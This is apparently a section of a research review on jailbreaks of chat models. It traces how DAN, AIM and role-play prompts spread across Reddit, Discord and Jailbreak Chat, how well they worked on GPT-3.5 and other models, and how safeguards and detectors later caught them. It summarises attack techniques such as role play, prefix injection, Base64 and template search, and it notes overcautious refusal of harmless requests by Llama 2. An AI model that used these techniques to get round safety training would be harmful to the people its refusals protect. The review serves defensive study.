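The competing objectives explanation has held up well. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They found that some attention heads, small components that carry information between words, supported refusal, while others pushed the model to keep writing. In a Llama 2 model, one jailbreak succeeded 16% of the time on a set of requests. Success rose to 64% when they amplified three of the continuation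 heads fivefold, and fell to 4% when they amplified three of the safety heads instead. Their jailbreak places text after the end of the user's message, which a chat website would not normally allow, so the numbers don't apply to the prompts on Jailbreak Chat.

Some evidence also suggests that a model continues from a compliant opening simply because text usually continues that way. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines attacks that write the first words of the answer for the model. When the experimenters cut off the model's attention to those words, harmful content fell from 64% to 25% of answers, even in a model that had never had safety training. Cutting the same amount of attention elsewhere changed nothing. This suggests that the opening doesn't work by switching off a special safety mechanism.

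Role play matters most for the site's prompts. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four role-play prompts that cut refusal rates in four open models from between 41% and 99% to about 10% or less. They also compared the models' internal states for harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones. With the role-play prompts, the difference between the two kept 75% to 80% of its usual strength where the model read the request, but only 9% to 14% where the answer was about to begin. The models' internal states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but this had little influence on the answer.

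Reversing the change inside the model restored refusals, so the weakened signal was probably part of the cause. A related set of edits also made the models refuse more harmless requests, with an increase of as much as 87 percentage points in one model. Chowdhury and colleagues also tested the parts of their prompts. The fictional scenario and the task instructions accounted for most of the increase in harmful answers, and had a much larger effect together than separately. Adding a persona to both raised harmful answers by only 12 points on average. Their personas were people such as military analysts, so a lawless character like DAN might well have a larger effect.

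*HARC* (2026) likewise finds that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate inside open models. A similar separation may underlie mismatched generalization. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study that includes Hausa, Swahili and Amharic, describes a model that understood the aim of a harmful request but did not refuse it.

Developers can narrow this mismatch without covering every case. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that safety training in 44 languages carried over to 16 others not included in the training. Attack success was at most 1.2 points higher in those 16. The result may not extend to ciphers, though, because human languages have a lot in common.

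Neither explanation covers every jailbreak. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) adds a third, lack of robustness, for kinds of harmful request that safety training includes but with too few examples, so that a slightly reworded request can get through. Wei et al.'s strongest combinations belong in the taxonomy's class for mixed attacks, because they combine Base64 with prefix injection.

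## Prompts in circulation and their success over time: Shen et al. and later studies

Liu et al. and Wei et al. took their public prompts from a single website. Shen et al. traced where such prompts came from and tested a wider selection. They found that Jailbreak Chat held a small share of the prompts in circulation and usually received them late. Many of the prompts they tested worked very well on the spring 2023 versions of ChatGPT, but most had stopped working on GPT-3.5 by November. Later studies suggest that models now resist old public prompts much better than they resist new attacks.

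### How Shen et al. collected the prompts

Shen et al. studied in-the-wild prompts, meaning prompts that ordinary users wrote and shared. They collected the prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. They posted a first version of the study in August 2023 and later extended the collection to the end of that year.

| | First version | Enlarged version |
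|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2022 to May 2023 | December 2022 to December 2023 |
| Prompts of all kinds | 6,387 | 15,140 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 666 | 1,405 |
| Of these, from Jailbreak Chat | 78 (11.7%) | 79 (5.6%) |
| Prompts in the main test | 24 | 55 |
| Models tested | 5 | 6 |

Both sets of numbers appear in later work. For example, *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for finding jailbreaks in large chat logs. The tool compares users' messages with 666 published jailbreak prompts, the same number as in the first version.

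On most platforms, Shen and colleagues relied on users' own tags to tell jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones. They counted every prompt on Jailbreak Chat as a jailbreak, since the site collected only jailbreaks. Three people then labelled random samples and almost always agreed with one another, but Shen and colleagues don't report how often the users' tags were wrong.

The tags seem to have been applied loosely. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,674 entries labeled as jailbreaks in Shen et al.'s public dataset, excluding those from Jailbreak Chat. (The number exceeds 1,405 probably because the dataset lists some prompts several times.) They wanted templates that work with any harmful question, and kept only about a third of the entries. Most of the rest were long role-play stories from FlowGPT, another prompt-sharing website, written to get explicit content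 and useless for anything else.

Shen et al. used a broader definition, so these entries aren't necessarily mistakes. But the collection contains far fewer than 1,405 reusable templates. Piet and colleagues found 76 usable templates on Jailbreak Chat, nearly all of the site's prompts, so the site probably supplied more than 5.6% of the collection's reusable templates.

### What a study of the site alone would miss

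Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreak prompts into families by the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The enlarged version has 131 families. The earliest large family consists of DAN and its close variants. Its first prompt appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. Prompts usually reached websites last, so anyone who watched only Jailbreak Chat would have learned of new ones about three weeks late on average.

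In the first version of Shen et al., one family of prompts appeared only on Discord, and two others circulated mostly there. Some Discord users asked others not to post their prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. The Discord-only family was particularly good at getting sexual and hateful content, so a study of Jailbreak Chat alone would have missed some effective prompts as well as some obscure ones.

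The separation wasn't complete, though. One of the families found mostly on Discord has "aim" and "niccolo" among its keywords, so it apparently includes AIM ("Always Intelligent and Machiavellian"), one of Jailbreak Chat's most popular prompts. And Shen and colleagues found their Discord servers through a public directory, so they can't have seen the most secretive groups.

The site also gave no information about authors. On other platforms, Shen et al. identified 28 accounts that kept improving jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days. Developers who block a prompt from one of these accounts can expect a revised version, but they couldn't tell from a list of anonymous templates which prompts are likely to be revised.

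It is less clear which platforms prompts were moving to. The first version describes a shift from public platforms to private ones, but the enlarged version describes one from online communities to prompt-sharing websites. Jailbreak Chat had stopped growing by then, so the second shift must have happened on other sites. Role-play stories on FlowGPT may account for much of it, in which case it is weak evidence of where people shared reusable templates.

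### How well the prompts worked in spring 2023

For the main test, Shen and colleagues took 13 scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy and had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each. They then chose five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and asked every question five times inside each prompt:

13 scenarios × 30 questions × 5 repeats × 11 families × 5 prompts = 107,250 attempts per model

The six models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and three open models. On GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 68.5%, compared with a baseline of 41.0%. The baseline is high because, as in Liu et al.'s study, some of the scenarios hardly needed a jailbreak. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of plain questions about political lobbying and 80.0% of those asking for financial advice. The jailbreak prompts lowered these rates to 89.6% and 74.6%.

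The last two columns of the table cover only the six scenarios in which GPT-3.5 answered fewer than 15% of plain questions: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy.

| Model | Plain, all 13 | Jailbreak, all 13 | Plain, six | Jailbreak, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 9% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 13% | 55% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 28% | 48% |
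| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 37% | 56% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 86% | 86% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 27% | 58% |

In these six scenarios, the prompts made GPT-3.5 nearly seven times as likely to answer. Its answer rate rose most for fraud, from 0.7% to 63.2%, and rose from 5.3% to 51.7% for illegal activity. Dolly answered almost everything even without a jailbreak, so the prompts had few refusals to bypass. They raised PaLM 2's answer rate less than GPT-3.5's, perhaps because people had written them for ChatGPT.

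The success rates on the OpenAI models are lower than Liu et al.'s, even after the correction for questions that needed no jailbreak. The two studies used different questions and prompts, but the judging probably explains part of the difference too, since Shen et al. counted a response as a success only if it answered the question.

Shen et al. used ChatGLM as the judge, although it was also one of the models under test. After seeing 15 labelled examples, it agreed with human labels on 90% of 400 responses. Without examples it agreed on only 60%, because it accepted nearly every response as an answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, found the opposite error when they gave GPT-4o mini a simple judging prompt based on Shen et al.'s. It missed every successful jailbreak in a set of 330 hard cases that excluded outright refusals. The accuracy of this method therefore depends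 heavily on the model and the examples. Still, errors in about a tenth of the labels can't explain a rise from 5% to 52%.

The best prompts performed well above average. Five had success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. The main test used model versions from March 2023, so it doesn't show whether the prompt worked throughout that period.

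Less common prompts did almost as well. Shen and colleagues tested 129 prompts from outside the 11 main families on GPT-3.5 and found an average success rate of 64.4%. Sixteen of them exceeded 95%, including eight from Discord, six from websites and two from Reddit. A developer who trained a model only against the most widespread prompts would have missed many effective ones.

### Why most of the prompts stopped working

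Shen and colleagues repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain questions | Main families, average | Main families, best prompt | Other prompts, average | Other prompts, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

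Success rates were almost unchanged between March and June. By November, 39 of the 55 main prompts, including those that had worked best before, had fallen below a 10% success rate. But the baseline rate for questions asked without a jailbreak prompt stayed the same, so the model had not become more cautious in general. A user was now about four times as likely to get an answer by asking plainly as by using one of these prompts.

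When Shen et al. put harmless questions such as 1 + 1 inside the prompts that no longer worked, the November model refused those too. They suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. This could have been a filter that recognised the prompts or training against them. Either way, the model was reacting to the jailbreak prompts, so the refusals are not evidence that it had got better at recognising harmful requests. Rewording the prompts restored part of their success, so the safeguard must have depended at least partly on their wording. Claude v1.3 had similarly refused a harmless question inside the AIM prompt in Wei et al.'s control.

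Recognising the prompts was nevertheless much more effective than the separate content filters of the time. Shen and colleagues tested three of these filters on the March version. OpenAI's moderation tool reduced the average success rate by 9.1 percentage points, and the other two reduced it by 3.0 and 1.9. But OpenAI's tool reduced the success rate of the most effective prompt by 43.1 points.

Shen et al.'s average success rate had fallen by only 1.4 points in June. This is hard to reconcile with Liu et al.'s rerun of the Jailbreak Chat prompts, in which success on GPT-3.5 had dropped sharply by the same month. OpenAI may have trained against the site's prompts before others, but the two studies differed in too many ways to tell.

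Three of the 129 less common prompts still exceeded 80% in November. Two came from Discord and one from FlowGPT.

### What happened to the site's prompts afterwards

Chao and colleagues used AIM as one of four baseline attacks in JailbreakBench, their 2024 benchmark of 100 harmful requests. The other three attacks are automatic. One uses a second model to rewrite the request repeatedly, one searches for a string of characters to add to the request, and one combines a hand-written template with a random search.

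| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM from Jailbreak Chat | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| Search for added characters | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Template with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

AIM had worked on most requests to both OpenAI models in Wei et al.'s test. Chao et al. think OpenAI probably blocked it because it was so popular. They tested the same November version of GPT-3.5 that refused simple sums in Shen et al.'s test, which supports their explanation. Yet the random search succeeded on 93% of requests to that version, so testing only AIM could have led the researchers to conclude wrongly that it was perfectly safe.

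AIM also had a 0% success rate against Meta's Llama 2, but that model refused more than 60% of harmless requests on the same topics, compared with 9% for Vicuna. Some of its resistance was therefore overcaution, which didn't stop the random search.

Piet and colleagues used the site differently, to study how well a detector keeps up as jailbreak prompts change. The Internet Archive had saved 188 copies of Jailbreak Chat's data between February and December 2023, including the vote counts. From these, Piet et al. simulated which prompts people might have used each day. Half of the simulated users chose prompts in proportion to their votes:

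chance of choosing a prompt = its net votes ÷ the net votes of all prompts on the site

Negative totals counted as zero. The other half chose the same way, but by how fast a prompt was gaining votes. Ten choices a day gave 3,000 samples. The researchers added about 900 jailbreaks from Shen et al.'s dataset and 19,650 ordinary requests from real chat logs.

A detector trained on the first month of this data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions raised the share of jailbreaks it caught over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7%, with false alarms held to 0.1% of ordinary requests.

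The simulation may exaggerate how fast attacks changed. It adds each prompt only on the day the prompt received the most votes, which could be long after someone posted it. Shen et al. saw no updates to the site after May, so any of its prompts that enter the simulation later in the year were already old. Votes also don't measure whether a prompt still worked, and by November most of the prompts in Shen et al.'s test no longer worked on GPT-3.5.

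The detector did far worse on attacks unlike anything in its training data. Piet et al. gave it prompts from two automatic attacks, and it caught 10% and 14% of those that had produced harmful answers. A second method separates the suspected template from the question, then tests whether the template also gets a model to answer other harmful questions. It caught 51% and 79%. This method depends less on what earlier jailbreaks looked like, but it missed more of the familiar jailbreaks than the detector did.

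### Resistance to old and new attacks in 2026

Huang and colleagues reran 11 published attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell with each newer model, most clearly within the same family. They count an attack as successful only if the response fully answers the original question. This explains why some attacks did much worse than their inventors had reported, but not the trend across models, because they used the same judge for every model. However, some small models resisted the more complicated attacks only because they couldn't follow them.

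Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. They sent 264 requests in 11 categories of harm, first plainly and then inside 11 known kinds of attack. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The rise was larger, about 21 percentage points, for the three models with at most 31 billion parameters.

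Role-play prompts and similar templates were still among the most effective attacks more than three years after DAN. The benchmark's exact prompts are secret, to keep developers from training against them, so readers can't tell whether any came from Jailbreak Chat.

Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to attacks than to plain requests. Maple et al. suggest several possible reasons, including that these models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. GPT-3.5 behaved in much the same way in November 2023. The 18.65% figure can't be compared directly with Shen et al.'s 68.5% because the two studies used different requests, attacks and definitions of a harmful answer.

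The benchmark also leaves out closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, and it covers only known types of attack. In *NeuronFuzz*, Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) optimised new templates on open models and then tried them on six proprietary ones, where the templates succeeded 44.1% of the time on average. The UK AI Security Institute had also jailbroken every system it had tried by December 2025. Someone who copies an old prompt from an archive of Jailbreak Chat is now unlikely to jailbreak a leading model, but a skilled attacker who develops a new prompt may well succeed.
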